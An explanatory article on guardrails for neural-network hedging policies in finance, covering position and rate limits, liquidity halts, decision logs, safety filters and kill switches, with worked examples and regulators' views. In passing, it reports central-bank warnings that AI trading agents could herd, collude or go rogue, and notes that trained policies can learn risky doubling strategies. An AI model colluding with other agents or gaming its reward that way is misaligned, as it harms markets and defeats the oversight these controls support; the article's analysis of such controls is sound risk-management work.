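# Guardrails for a learned hedging policy: action limits, liquidity halts, decision logs and shut-off rules

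## How a learned hedge works and where its guardrails sit

A hedge is a position that offsets some of the risk of another position. Banks hedge the options they sell, and investment funds hedge the shares they own when they want less exposure to the market without selling. A formula, a fixed rule or a trader's judgement usually sets the size of the hedge. A learned hedging policy instead uses a trained model, typically a neural network, that takes in market data and returns the position to hold. Guardrails are the conventional programs and human procedures that cap the model's positions, stop it when markets become hard to trade, record its decisions and set out when the firm should slow it down or switch it off.

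Firms want guardrails because they can't tell from a network's weights what it will do in a market unlike its training data, and a badly sized hedge can lose more money than having no hedge.

### Options, deltas and overlays

An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price (the strike) on or before a set date. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. Suppose a bank sells a client a call on one share with a strike of $100. If the share ends at $120, the bank owes $20. If it ends at $90, the bank owes nothing and keeps the price the client paid for the call.

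An option's delta is how much its price changes when the price of the underlying asset rises by one unit. For a call whose strike is close to the current share price, delta is about 0.5, so the bank in the example can protect itself by buying half a share, which is called a delta hedge. If the share price then rises by $1, the bank loses roughly 50 cents on the option and gains 50 cents on the share. Delta changes with the share price and with time, so the bank has to keep adjusting its holding. The formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 gives the delta of a simple option, and hedging with that delta is still the usual benchmark. In their idealised market, where trading is continuous and free, the delta hedge removes the risk entirely. In a real market every adjustment costs money, so the desk has to decide how much risk to accept in order to spend less on trading.

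An overlay applies the same idea to a whole portfolio. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of an S&P 500 index tracker and wants to cut its exposure for a while without selling the holding. It can short the index, either by borrowing and selling it or by selling futures, and profit if the index falls. The overlay position *a* is expressed as a fraction of the holding. At *a* = −0.4 the fund is short $40 million, so if the index falls 10%, the fund loses $10 million on the holding and gains $4 million on the overlay. At *a* = 0 there is no overlay, and a positive *a* adds to the exposure.

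Risk managers also limit what each trading desk may hold, lose or trade, whether a person or a model makes the decisions. In this example, the fund's overlay must stay between −0.6 and 0 and may change by at most 0.1, or $10 million, a day. The ceiling of 0 prevents the overlay from becoming a bet on rising prices, and the floor of −0.6 leaves the fund with at least 40% of its original exposure.

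### Training a network to hedge

Hans Buehler, then at JP Morgan, and three co-authors gave the learned approach its name. Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, a preprint that appeared in a journal the following year, replaced the hedging formula with a neural network. Its inputs can include prices, implied volatilities, news signals, risk limits and the hedge's own past positions. Its output is the quantity of each hedging asset to hold until the next trading date. At the end of the period the bank's profit or loss is

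PL = −Z + p₀ + Σ δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − C

where Z is what the bank owes on the options, p₀ is the cash it starts with, δₖ is the hedge it holds from date k to date k+1, S is the price of the hedging asset and C is the total cost of trading.

Godin (2026), in *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?*, describes a training program that simulates a large number of price paths, runs the network along each, and computes a single measure of risk from the hedging errors at the end. The program then adjusts the network's weights to lower that measure and repeats the process. One common measure is expected shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of paths. No one has to supply the correct hedge for any given day. Godin classes the method as reinforcement learning, meaning that a program learns which actions to take from a numerical score, though some colleagues object that the feedback arrives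 only at the end of each path. He adds that the method needs no trial-and-error exploration, because it assumes the hedge doesn't affect prices and can therefore calculate directly how a different position would have changed the result. A policy trained this way therefore does not need to experiment with live money.

The score includes the debt Z as well as the hedge. A hedge that loses a little on most paths and pays out on the disastrous ones looks like a poor investment on its own, but training favours it because it improves the expected shortfall of the hedge and debt combined.

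A policy trained on a score of this kind can still learn to do something other than hedge. In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to hedge a short position in a straddle (a call and a put with the same strike) on the S&P 500. In simulations without trading costs, its average squared hedging error was about a sixth of delta hedging's. But the group had previously shown that such policies can learn doubling strategies, which increase the position after each loss to try to win the money back. They therefore added a penalty to the training score that rises with the probability that the shortfall at any date exceeds the hedging portfolio's initial value.

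A policy also learns the flaws of its simulator. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hedger that was trained on simulated prices and remained competitive with conventional hedges on real market data. It behaved much as it had in simulation, so it was exposed wherever the simulator was wrong. The yearly samples were too small for strong statistical claims. But Risk.net's topic page *Deep hedging* lists a study in which the data-driven hedge did 30% worse than conventional hedging in the most realistic simulations, those with rough volatility.

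### A published overlay and its numbers

The guardrails come from the closing discussion of *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (Lucius, Koch and colleagues, 2025), which builds an overlay for the S&P 500. The paper trains the policy on daily data from 2005 to 2017, picks the best version on 2018–2019 and tests it on 2020–2023.

The policy receives eight features over a window of 30 days. Three come from option prices: the implied volatility of 30-day options (the size of market moves that their prices imply), the gap between 91-day and 30-day implied volatility, and the skew, which is how much higher implied volatility is for puts than for calls. Two more are the VIX volatility index and the ten-year Treasury yield. The other three measure how much the index has actually moved over 21, 30 and 91 days. The inputs omit the overlay's current position, although the cost of any trade depends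 on it. A small network turns these inputs into a number between −2 and 2, in units of the exposure to be hedged. In the configuration behind the main results, the policy trades only on every 25th step, and trades incur 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in transaction costs plus 8 in slippage, the gap between the expected and the actual price. For the fund with $100 million, changing the overlay by 0.1 would cost $18,000.

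On the test years, the overlay had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation, usually stated per year) of 0.50, compared with about 0.22 for holding the index. The overlay's 95% confidence interval lay above zero but overlapped the index's, and Lucius and colleagues "stop short of claiming formal dominance". Retraining from three random starting points gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.45.

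There is reason to discount even the 0.50. The authors tried twelve combinations of trading frequency and slippage and chose the one with "the most robust test Sharpe", so they used the test years to help select the result that those years were meant to check. The chosen combination also has the slowest trading and the lowest slippage in the set. A desk can choose how often it trades, but its slippage depends on the market. Trading once every 25 days for four years also gives only about 40 decisions.

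Several of the figures do not fit together:

- The cleaned data set "spans 18,018 trading days". Nineteen years contain about 4,800.
- The test contains 7,529 steps, against roughly 1,000 trading days in 2020–2023. Lucius and colleagues attribute the excess to overlapping episodes.
- One passage puts the annual volatility of a 50/50 mix of overlay and index below 7% in the test years. Another puts it closer to 10%. The daily deviation in their table implies about 5%.
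- The text has the overlay trimming a small part of the loss in 2022. In the yearly breakdown it lost 0.57% that year, on top of the index's 18.29%. It lost money in 2023 as well, yet the table of results by period gives it a positive Sharpe ratio for 2022–2023.
- The printed code uses a position limit of 1 and a cost of 1 basis point, where the main results use 2 and 18.

The step count may matter most, because counting the same days several times would be enough to produce the paper's one statistically significant finding. By the usual approximation, four years of returns with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 give a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 1.5, which includes zero. If all 7,529 steps counted as separate days, the interval would shrink to about 0.1 to 0.9, which excludes zero. The design is still a useful example of how people build these overlays, but I would not base a limit or an alarm threshold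 on the paper's performance figures.

### What the reward leaves out

At each step the policy's reward, apart from a scaling factor, is

reward = aR − κ|a − a′|

where R is the index's return over the next step, a is the overlay position, a′ is the position before the trade and κ is the cost per unit traded. This is the overlay's own profit and nothing else. The $100 million holding does not appear. If the index rises steadily, the best position under this reward is *a* = 2, which would triple the fund's exposure.

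Adding the holding to the formula would not fix this alone. The combined profit is R + aR minus costs, and the first R is the same whatever the overlay does. A policy that maximises the average of this sum will therefore learn the same behaviour as one trained on the overlay's profit alone. The holding affects what the policy learns only when the score penalises large losses more than in proportion, as expected shortfall does. A dollar that the overlay earns on a day when the holding falls is then worth more than a dollar it earns on a good day. Lucius and colleagues describe their reward as emphasising the trade-off between mean and variance, but the formula they print is linear in profit. They account for risk when they pick the version with the best validation Sharpe ratio, which reflects only the overlay's risk.

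Such a policy is closer to a market-timing strategy than to a hedge in Buehler's sense. It may still offset losses when the patterns in its training data happen to favour that. In 2008–2009 the overlay had a Sharpe ratio of 0.82, compared with −0.29 for the index, but those years were part of the training data. The yearly breakdown shows that the overlay lost money along with the index in 2022, the one long decline in the test period.

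For the fund in the example, the ceiling of 0 thus prevents positive positions, which training did not do. The permitted band from −0.6 to 0 also covers only 15% of the network's output range of −2 to 2, so the limits could easily determine the position on many days.

In one short passage, Lucius and colleagues advise firms to cap the policy's positions at the desk's own limits, stop trading when measures of liquidity worsen, and record what the policy observed and proposed. They also recommend dashboards that track the rolling Sharpe ratio, turnover, realised costs and the policy's drift from benchmark hedges, and they call for "clear criteria for throttling or disabling the strategy". They do not propose a liquidity measure, a threshold or a criterion, and they report no run with the guardrails in place. Their main tables include no delta hedge against which a reader could measure drift.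 Their simulator can model market impact, the effect of a trade on the price, but they set it to zero and charged the same costs throughout, including in March 2020. Their tests therefore never included the conditions in which a liquidity halt would apply.

### The decision loop

The guardrails and the policy form a loop that runs once per decision. Suppose the fund's overlay stands at −0.30 and volatility has just jumped.

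1. Observe. The system collects the day's inputs and checks that they are complete and recent. Lucius and colleagues, for instance, carry an old implied volatility forward for at most two calendar days before treating it as missing.
2. Propose. The network returns −0.75. This is the proposed action, and no trade has happened yet.
3. Clip. The desk limit turns −0.75 into −0.60, the nearest permitted value. The daily limit then allows a move of only 0.10 from −0.30, which leaves −0.40.
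4. Check liquidity. The system compares trading conditions, such as the gap between buying and selling prices, with set thresholds for an order of $10 million. If they fail, a liquidity halt stops the trade and a fallback hedge takes over. The fallback may be as simple as staying at −0.30.
5. Trade. The order goes to the market, which fills $8 million of it. The overlay now stands at −0.38, the executed action, and at 18 basis points the trade has cost $14,400.
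6. Log. The decision log stores the inputs, the proposal of −0.75, both reductions, the liquidity reading and the result of −0.38.
7. Monitor. Over days and weeks, staff or a program compare the policy's positions, costs and results with those of a benchmark hedge. A lasting departure may lead the firm to throttle the policy, which means cutting its permitted size, speed or frequency, or to disable it.

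The network is used only in the second step. Conventional code and people handle the rest, and by the fifth step the position is about half of what the policy proposed. The guardrails limit the damage from a bad proposal, but they also reduce the benefit of a good one. If the index falls 5% the next day, the holding loses $5 million and the overlay earns $1.9 million, compared with $3.75 million at the proposed −0.75. If the index rises 5% instead, the same limits save the fund $1.85 million.

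The effect of a per-trade limit also depends on how often the policy trades, and a limit that is sensible for one schedule can make the hedge useless on another. Under a limit of 0.1 per trade, a fund that trades daily needs six days to move from no overlay to the full −0.6. On the 25-day schedule that Lucius and colleagues used, the same six trades would take more than 125 trading days, or about half a year.

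### Live use in late 2026

JP Morgan is the best-documented user of learned hedging. Risk.net's *JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging* reported that the bank had begun using machine learning to hedge part of its standard index options book. By the time of Risk.net's *Equity derivatives house of the year* for 2022, a machine-learning system was pricing up to 70% of the bank's Euro Stoxx 50 options book, and the bank was piloting deep hedging itself for cliquets, options whose strike resets at set dates. *JP Morgan’s deep hedging reaches cliquets* later reported that the Euro Stoxx version was live and that an S&P version would follow.

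More recent evidence comes from tasks related to hedging. Risk.net's *Equity derivatives house of the year* for 2026 reports that a JP Morgan tool that learns from simulated scenarios how to carry out share buy-backs became the core strategy for all of the bank's buy-backs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2025. These totalled more than $7 billion over 16 deals. WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank withdrew a deep-learning model for executing currency trades, launched in 2019, because of its complexity and problems with interpreting data. The bank replaced it with simpler models that are easier to explain to clients.

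These are dealer systems, which hedge options the bank has sold or carry out orders it has accepted. They are weak evidence about an overlay on a fund's share portfolio, where no contract defines what the hedge must cover.

Autonomous trading agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions with little supervision, are at an earlier stage in mainstream markets. Lyudvig (2026) reported in November, in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, that nearly half of the firms in a survey had generative AI in production, but that autonomy was still limited. Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Adoption figures need some caution because, as Alexander and Xiao (2026) warned in *An agentic bank?*, firms have no clear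 definition of AI agent adoption and no agreed way to measure the return on it.

Research systems are advancing faster than the systems trading desks use. Liu (2026), in *SOTA*, trained a language model to choose option strategies and left the selection of individual contracts to fixed rules. Over six months of data it had not trained on, the model returned 18.3% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.60 in a test environment, without live money. The result was fragile, as the return fell to −2.7% when the model also received news during reinforcement learning.

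Automated trading has gone furthest in crypto markets, where bots already trade on the exchanges. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes the head of the analytics firm Nansen as expecting trading through agents to be the norm by 2028. Asset managers are more constrained. *FILS US 2026* (Barnes, 2026) reports that panellists from large asset managers at a bond-market conference welcomed automation but said that obligations to clients must determine how far it goes.

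## Four views on how to keep a learned hedge within bounds

A firm that runs a learned hedging policy must decide what to rely on when the policy is wrong. It can put simple limits around the network, train the network to work within those limits, let it make only small adjustments to a familiar formula, or give final authority to people and systems that had no part in building it. Supporters of each option worry about different failures.

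### Simple limits around a finished policy

Lucius and colleagues give little argument for the guardrails they recommend, but the rest of their paper contains most of the reasons for them. They call their approach model agnostic, meaning that the overlay can run alongside a desk's existing pricing software and take in other inputs. The limits depend even less on the model. A rule that keeps the overlay between −0.6 and 0 needs only the network's output, so the firm can retrain or replace the network without changing the rule. This is useful because Lucius and colleagues expect firms to retrain their policies periodically as volatility changes.

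Simple rules also make the overlay easier to approve. An investment committee can understand a cap of 60% of the holding without knowing anything about neural networks. A programmer can check the code that enforces the cap by trying a few numbers on either side of it. Nobody can check the network that way, because its input is 240 numbers (eight features over 30 days). Lucius and colleagues want the firm to state the cap as a fraction of the fund's net assets, so that the overlay uses up "a clearly defined risk budget" and the firm can handle it like any other position under its existing procedures.

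The cap also lets the fund calculate in advance how much one bad decision can cost. If the index rises 10% while the overlay is at −0.6, the overlay loses $6 million on the $100 million holding, which is the most it can lose for a rise of that size, whatever the network outputs.

Many small decisions can still add up to a large loss. A policy that moved the overlay back and forth by 0.1 every trading day would never break the fund's limits, but at $18,000 a trade it would cost about $4.5 million a year. This is one reason the wrapper needs monitoring as well as limits.

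### Limits in the training

A policy can obey every limit and still hedge badly, because clipping its output caps the size of the position without improving the policy's decisions. Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, argues that rare events such as flash crashes and sudden losses of liquidity dominate the risk of a book of equity and volatility positions. A policy trained for good average results can look competitive for a long time and then lose heavily in one of these events.

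Zhang therefore trains the policy to reduce its expected shortfall while a safety filter is running. The filter is a separate program that changes each proposed action as little as possible to satisfy all the limits. Because the policy trains on trades that have passed through the filter, it can learn what works within the limits.

This could matter under the fund's daily limit. Suppose a policy trained in a simulator with no limit on trading. It may have learned to hold no overlay until volatility jumps and then go straight to −0.6. The daily limit spreads that move over six days, and the fall may be over by then. A policy trained under the limit could learn to start earlier and accept the cost of some false alarms, but it would need its current position among its inputs.

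The idea belongs to a wider field called safe reinforcement learning. Bista's general textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats it as an established branch of the subject, with examples from drones and communication networks. Many methods in the field enforce limits only on average, but a trading desk's limit applies at every decision. An overlay that stands at −0.5 on nine days and −0.9 on the tenth averages −0.54, which satisfies an average limit of −0.6 but breaks the desk's limit one day in ten. Zhang insists that limits must hold "at each decision, not only on average", and so keeps the filter in place after training rather than relying on the network to obey the limits.

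Limits built into training take longer to change. If the fund's risk committee raises the floor from −0.6 to −0.4 in a bad week, a programmer can update the clipping rule by editing one number. But the policy was trained with a floor of −0.6, and until someone retrains it, it may keep choosing hedges that depend on later positions below −0.4. Zhang's evidence also comes entirely from simulated markets.

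### A benchmark with a small correction

Whether the limits act during training or afterwards, a network still chooses the position. Lucius and colleagues say that familiar inputs let risk managers trace the network's decisions, but they don't explain any individual trade. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, starts from the complaint that "neural hedges are hard to audit" and takes the network out before trading begins. Zernikov trains a network to hedge S&P 500 call options, measures how its hedge differs from the Black-Scholes delta, and has a program search for a short formula that reproduces the difference. The hedge that trades is then

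hedge = Black-Scholes delta + correction

with the result kept between 0 and 1. The correction can depend on the option's time to expiry, its implied volatility and the ratio F/K, where K is the strike and F is the forward price, the price agreed today for delivery of the index at expiry.

The correction formula selected for 2017 is F/K − 1.045. When F equals K, the correction is −0.045, so a delta of 0.50 becomes a hedge of 0.455. When F is 15% below K, the correction is −0.195, so any call with a delta below 0.195 gets no hedge. A risk manager can easily find this gap before the first trade and decide whether to accept it, whereas the same gap in a network could go unnoticed until it cost money.

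Desks already know the Black-Scholes delta and its weaknesses, so a reviewer only has to judge the correction. The correction also has an economic explanation. When the index falls, implied volatility usually rises, which offsets part of the fall in a call's price, so a smaller hedge can be enough. A desk can therefore watch for periods when the relationship between the index and implied volatility weakens.

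Zernikov presents the formulas as a research method and doesn't recommend that firms hedge this way. The method's only limit on the correction is that the final hedge must stay between 0 and 1, so a firm that wants the hedge to stay close to the benchmark would have to add its own cap. The formulas can also copy the network's mistakes. In 2022, both the formulas and the network did worse than Black-Scholes on the measure used in training.

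This approach needs a reasonable benchmark to correct. The seller of an option can use its delta, but the fund with the overlay would have to choose its own benchmark, perhaps a constant −0.30 that the policy may move by 0.05 in either direction. With that limit, the fund would have aimed for −0.35 instead of −0.40 on the day described in the decision loop, when the policy proposed −0.75. A tight cap makes the policy easier to trust but leaves it less room to help in a crisis.

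### Controls that the model's builders do not own

Regulators also worry that a firm's own staff may set the limits badly or override them under pressure. After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national supervisors examined how firms check orders before sending them to an exchange. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had such checks, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The non-binding briefing calls for hard blocks, which reject an order outright and which traders can't override on their own, and for monitoring by a risk function independent of the trading desk.

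The case for independence is particularly strong when a network does the trading. If the people who built the simulator overlooked a kind of market, they may well overlook it again when they choose the limits. A check on the order doesn't depend on their understanding of the model, and it can catch errors from a faulty data feed or a program that repeats the same order, as well as bad proposals from the network. ESMA says firms should allow for trading signals from reinforcement learning and neural networks, among other sources, when they set these checks. Human approval doesn't exempt a system from the rules, because ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program sets the timing, price or quantity of an order, even when a trader has to approve it.

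Accountability gives managers another reason to want controls that work whether or not anyone understands the network. In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that oversees UK financial stability, spoke about trading agents that traders may not fully understand. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported his warning that heads of trading would have to answer for anything that went wrong.

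A single firm cannot see some dangers from the inside. Suppose 1,000 funds run overlays like the one in the example, and their policies all read the same volatility index and option prices. When volatility jumps, each fund sells $10 million of index futures, which is within its daily limit. Together they sell $10 billion into a falling market. The Bank of England is studying this kind of behaviour. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests would focus on herding. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that in November the committee examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported that Hall also saw a risk of collusion between agents and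 a threat to the supply of liquidity.

The speed of AI progress strengthens the argument for controls that don't rely on knowing the model. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in Sintra that advances in the spring had surprised central bankers and that she expected more surprises (Breeden, 2026). The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

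These warnings are about AI agents in general and are based largely on scenarios and simulations. They apply more to policies that trade within the day than to an overlay that trades every 25 days, although slow policies could also herd if they traded on the same dates.

### Where the views meet

A firm can combine all four approaches, and their proponents already mix them. Lucius and colleagues build position limits and trading costs into their simulator and also recommend clipping afterwards. Zhang's filter also works on a policy trained without it, so a firm could use it as a wrapper. Zernikov clips the final hedge. ESMA wants independent oversight, but it also wants firms to code hard limits into the trading algorithm where possible.

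For the fund, a combined system might train the policy within the band from −0.6 to 0, clip its output to the same band, compare it with a constant overlay and send every order through a check that the risk department controls. These layers have to stay consistent, so a new floor of −0.4 would mean changing the order check and the clipping rule and probably retraining the policy. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests after a change to risk thresholds and after retraining, so one decision by the risk committee could lead to two rounds of testing. Good outer controls can also hide a deteriorating policy from anyone who looks only at executed positions.

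The authors don't argue with one another directly. Zhang's paper came first. Lucius and colleagues, writing a month later, don't cite it, and Zernikov cites neither. ESMA and the central banks write for firms and supervisors. The three research papers also give their policies different tasks: an overlay on the S&P 500, a simulated book of S&P 500 and VIX positions, and single call options hedged daily with no trading costs. Their results therefore can't show which approach is best, but their recommendations differ on five points.

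1. Where limits act. Lucius and colleagues would apply them to the network's output, and Zhang would apply them during training as well. A firm that followed Zernikov's approach would limit the correction to the benchmark, while ESMA puts its main emphasis on the order.
2. Whether to stop in thin markets. Lucius and colleagues would halt trading when liquidity worsens. Zhang would limit the size of the order to what the market can absorb. A halt avoids terrible prices but can leave the fund with an outdated hedge when it most needs a new one.
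3. What a log must prove. For Lucius and colleagues, a record of inputs and proposals is material for later analysis. Zhang wants the log to show which limit changed a trade and by how much. ESMA expects a firm to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, which is harder to establish from a list of numbers.
4. What a departure from the benchmark means. Lucius and colleagues list drift from benchmark hedges among the things to monitor, as a possible sign of trouble. In Zernikov's work the departure is the useful thing that the network has learned, so an alarm that removed it would remove the reason for having the network.
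5. Who or what switches the policy off. Lucius and colleagues leave the criteria to the firm, Zhang proposes automatic triggers, and ESMA wants an independent risk function watching alongside the trader. Computer Weekly reported that the Bank of England and its partners were considering whether markets also need a switch of their own. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes Breeden as saying that a human check on every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". Yet in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of the group worried that a kill switch could itself disrupt critical functions.

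## Whether to clip the policy's output or train it with the limits

Training a policy with the limits takes more work than clipping a finished one, and the firm may have to repeat that work when the limits change. The extra work is worthwhile only if the resulting policy hedges better than one trained without the limits and clipped in live trading. Most of the evidence for expecting this comes from robotics.

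### Clips, rate limits and squashed outputs

Call the proposed position p, the current position a′, the lowest and highest permitted positions L and U, and the largest permitted change r. The two basic limits are

position clip: max(L, min(U, p))

rate limit: max(a′ − r, min(a′ + r, p))

For the fund, L is −0.6, U is 0 and r is 0.1. Suppose the overlay stands at −0.3 and the policy proposes −0.8. The position clip allows −0.6, and the rate limit then allows only −0.4. The fund therefore has a short position of $40 million instead of the proposed $80 million, so $40 million of the hedge is missing. If the policy keeps proposing −0.8, the fund can add $20 million of that over the next two days by moving to −0.5 and then −0.6. It can't add the other $20 million because that would take the position below the floor.

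The order of the two limits matters when the position is already out of bounds. Suppose the risk committee raises the floor to −0.4 while the overlay stands at −0.6 and the policy would keep it there. Clipping first and then applying the rate limit gives −0.5, which still breaks the new floor. Applying the rate limit first and then clipping gives −0.4, but requires a $20 million trade, twice the daily limit. The firm has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

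A squashed output makes a breach impossible from the start. The network's last step passes its raw output z through the tanh function, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and stretches the result to fit the permitted band:

a = (L + U)/2 + tanh(z) × (U − L)/2

For the fund, the squashed output is −0.3 + 0.3 tanh(z), where z is the raw output. A raw output of 0 gives −0.3, −1 gives about −0.53, and none reaches −0.6. Squashing should be part of training, because applying a curve of this shape, centred on −0.3, to a finished policy's proposals would also change proposals that broke no limit. For example, a permitted −0.6 would become about −0.53.

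Clipping during training also has a drawback, because the network learns nothing from a decision when its proposal is beyond the limit. Training improves the network by calculating how a slightly different position would have changed the score, but beyond the limit a slightly different proposal leads to the same trade. Tanh flattens gradually and leaves a faint signal, about 1% of full strength at z = −3. Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath (2026), in *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact*, used a smoothed clip for this reason when training a simulated options dealer.

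### One-sided limits and combined hedges

A limit on size alone, such as |a| ≤ 0.6, allows the overlay to add to the fund's index exposure as well as reduce it. At +0.6 the fund has $160 million of exposure, so a 10% fall in the index costs it $16 million, compared with $10 million without the overlay. The fund's own limit prevents this by capping a at 0. The overlay can still lose money when the index rises, but it can't deepen the loss from a fall.

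A dealer's exposure can change sign, so the limits have to switch between permitting long and short positions. Aubert and colleagues let their dealer hold between −1 and +1 shares per option. A dealer who has sold calls needs to own shares, but this range also allows a short position, which would add to the loss when the price rises. They rely on a penalty in the training score to discourage such positions.

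Clipping each contract separately can also unbalance a hedge that combines two contracts. Suppose a policy proposes −80 units of one contract and +40 of another, and a unit of the second moves twice as much with the market as a unit of the first. The market exposures cancel, since −80 + 2 × 40 = 0. With a limit of 50 on each contract, clipping them separately gives (−50, +40). The net exposure is now +30, which is a bet on rising prices. Scaling both positions by the same factor gives (−50, +25), which keeps the exposure at zero but shrinks the hedge to 62.5% of its proposed size.

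Projection is a more general method. It picks the permitted trade closest to the proposal, so it protects only the features of the hedge that the distance measure includes. With straight-line distance, projection gives (−50, +40), as clipping does. If the measure also includes the squared error in net market exposure, with equal weight, the result is (−50, +28). As that weight grows, the result approaches (−50, +25).

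### Zhang's filter, term by term

Tail-Safe, the system that Zhang proposes, finds its projection by solving a quadratic program at every step. That is an optimisation problem in which a program minimises a squared distance subject to a list of constraints. The quantity to minimise is

½(u − v)ᵀH(u − v) + cᵀu + ρΣζᵢ

Here v is the proposed trade and u is the trade that the filter sends to the market. Both are vectors of position changes, with one entry per contract. H defines how distance is measured, c stands for trading costs, and each ζ is a slack, the amount by which the filter violates a constraint, with a high penalty ρ.

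Without the cost term, the filter would not change a permitted trade. Zhang proves that with the term, the filter returns the permitted trade closest to v − H⁻¹c. For one contract with H = 1 and c = 0.01, a proposed purchase of 0.10 shrinks to 0.09, as one would expect of a cost, but a proposed sale of 0.10 grows to 0.11. A firm that copied the formula would have to reverse the sign of c for sales.

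The barrier condition comes from control engineering. A control barrier function h measures the distance to a limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative outside it. For the fund's floor, h = a + 0.6. The filter requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − k)h(now) − ζ

where k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining distance that one step may use up. With k = 0.5, an overlay at −0.3 may go to −0.45, then −0.525, then about −0.56. With k = 1 the condition is an ordinary limit. This gradual approach makes sense for a drone, which has to brake before it reaches a wall. An overlay can stop at once, so the fund would gain little from it on a plain position limit. It has more use for quantities that the market can also move, such as leverage or cumulative losses, and Zhang writes barrier functions for both.

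Zhang's next constraint, the no-trade band, requires the exposure after each trade to lie within a set distance of a target. The name is misleading, because a no-trade band normally means that a desk leaves its position alone while the hedging error is small. If the fund's target were −0.30 with a tolerance of 0.05, the exposure after every trade would have to be between −0.35 and −0.25, whatever the network proposed. A tight band turns the system into a benchmark hedge with a small correction, much like Zernikov's formulas.

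Zhang's rate limit needs the same care, because it caps the difference between today's trade and yesterday's rather than the change in position. Suppose the cap is 0.05 and the fund sold 0.10 yesterday. Today it must sell at least 0.05, even if it wants to stop. If the overlay is at −0.58, that sale takes it to −0.63, below the floor. The filter would allow this because it can relax the floor, which is a barrier condition with slack, but not the rate limit. A firm that wants to cap daily changes in position should use the separate minimum and maximum on each trade, which Zhang also includes.

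The sign gate requires every trade to agree in direction with several signals, by at least a margin δ. The signals may be standard hedging sensitivities or estimates from the learned model itself, though using the model's estimates would make the gate depend on the network it is supposed to check. With a single contract and two signals that disagree, no trade passes if δ is above zero. Even a trade of zero fails, because its agreement with each signal is zero. Zhang reports that the gate acts more often when volatility jumps.

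Slack can't resolve such a conflict because it applies only to the barrier conditions, so the problem has no solution when the other constraints contradict one another. Zhang calls these cases rare in the tests, and the system handles them with penalties and a log entry. To keep the problem solvable, Zhang tightens the band and the rate limit near an option's expiry and in extreme volatility. But tightening only removes permitted trades, so it can't resolve an existing conflict. At best, it keeps the position further from later ones.

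For the fund's single overlay, each of these constraints is a range of permitted trades. Ignoring the cost term, the filter clips the proposed trade to the overlap of these ranges, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. The quadratic program is worth its complexity for a portfolio of several contracts whose risks interact.

### What the guarantee covers

Zhang proves that a portfolio that starts inside its limits stays inside them if the quadratic program has a solution, every slack is zero, and the market departs from the filter's forecast by less than a known bound.

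Zhang reports no breach of a hard constraint in tests where the program had a solution with zero slack. Such a solution is by definition a trade that satisfies every constraint, so this result mainly shows that the solver works. It would be more useful to know how often such a solution exists in a bad market, but a simulator can't establish that.

The bound on market moves is harder to meet. Limits often depend on prices, so a fund can break one without trading. Suppose the cap is 60% of net assets, as Lucius and colleagues would state it, and the fund is at the cap with a $100 million holding and a $60 million short. If the index jumps 10%, the holding is worth $110 million and the short grows to $66 million. After the $6 million loss on the short, net assets are $104 million. The short is now 63.5% of net assets, which is over the cap.

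Zhang's proof deals with this by adding a safety margin to the barrier condition, large enough to absorb the biggest possible surprise. The quadratic program as printed has no such margin, so with zero slack it keeps the portfolio within its limits only if the market moves as the filter's model predicts. A firm can add the margin, but has to choose its size. To stay under the cap after a 10% jump in the index, the fund would have to limit its overlay to about 57% of net assets, and a 20% jump would still push it over. An overlay of 37.5% or less would stay under the cap however far the index rose, but the fund would give up more than a third of the permitted hedge.

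A plain clip has the same weakness because it also acts only when the policy trades. On the 25-day schedule, a fund could stay over its limit for five weeks before either safeguard corrected it. Price-dependent limits therefore need a daily check, whether or not the policy is due to trade.

### Policies that meet the limits for the first time

Clipping a finished policy can work as well as training it with the limits. This is true when today's position affects only today's result, and the score rises to a single peak as the position changes and then falls. If the peak lies below the floor, the best permitted position is the floor itself, which is what the clip returns, so training with the limit could not improve the result.

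This logic fails when there are trading costs or rate limits, because they tie one day's position to the next. Suppose the index falls 5% a day in a two-day crash, then rises 4% a day for the next two days. The overlay starts at −0.3, and the policy proposes −0.8 on each day the index falls and −0.1 on each day it rises. The figures below apply each day's return to the original $100 million and leave out trading costs.

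| Limits in force | Overlay on the four days | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8, −0.8, −0.1, −0.1 | $7.2 million |
| Position limit | −0.6, −0.6, −0.1, −0.1 | $5.2 million |
| Position and rate limits | −0.4, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 | $1.7 million |

The position limit costs $2 million and the rate limit another $3.5 million. The fund builds its hedge too late for the crash and is still unwinding it during the recovery, because the policy's timing suited a market in which it could trade freely.

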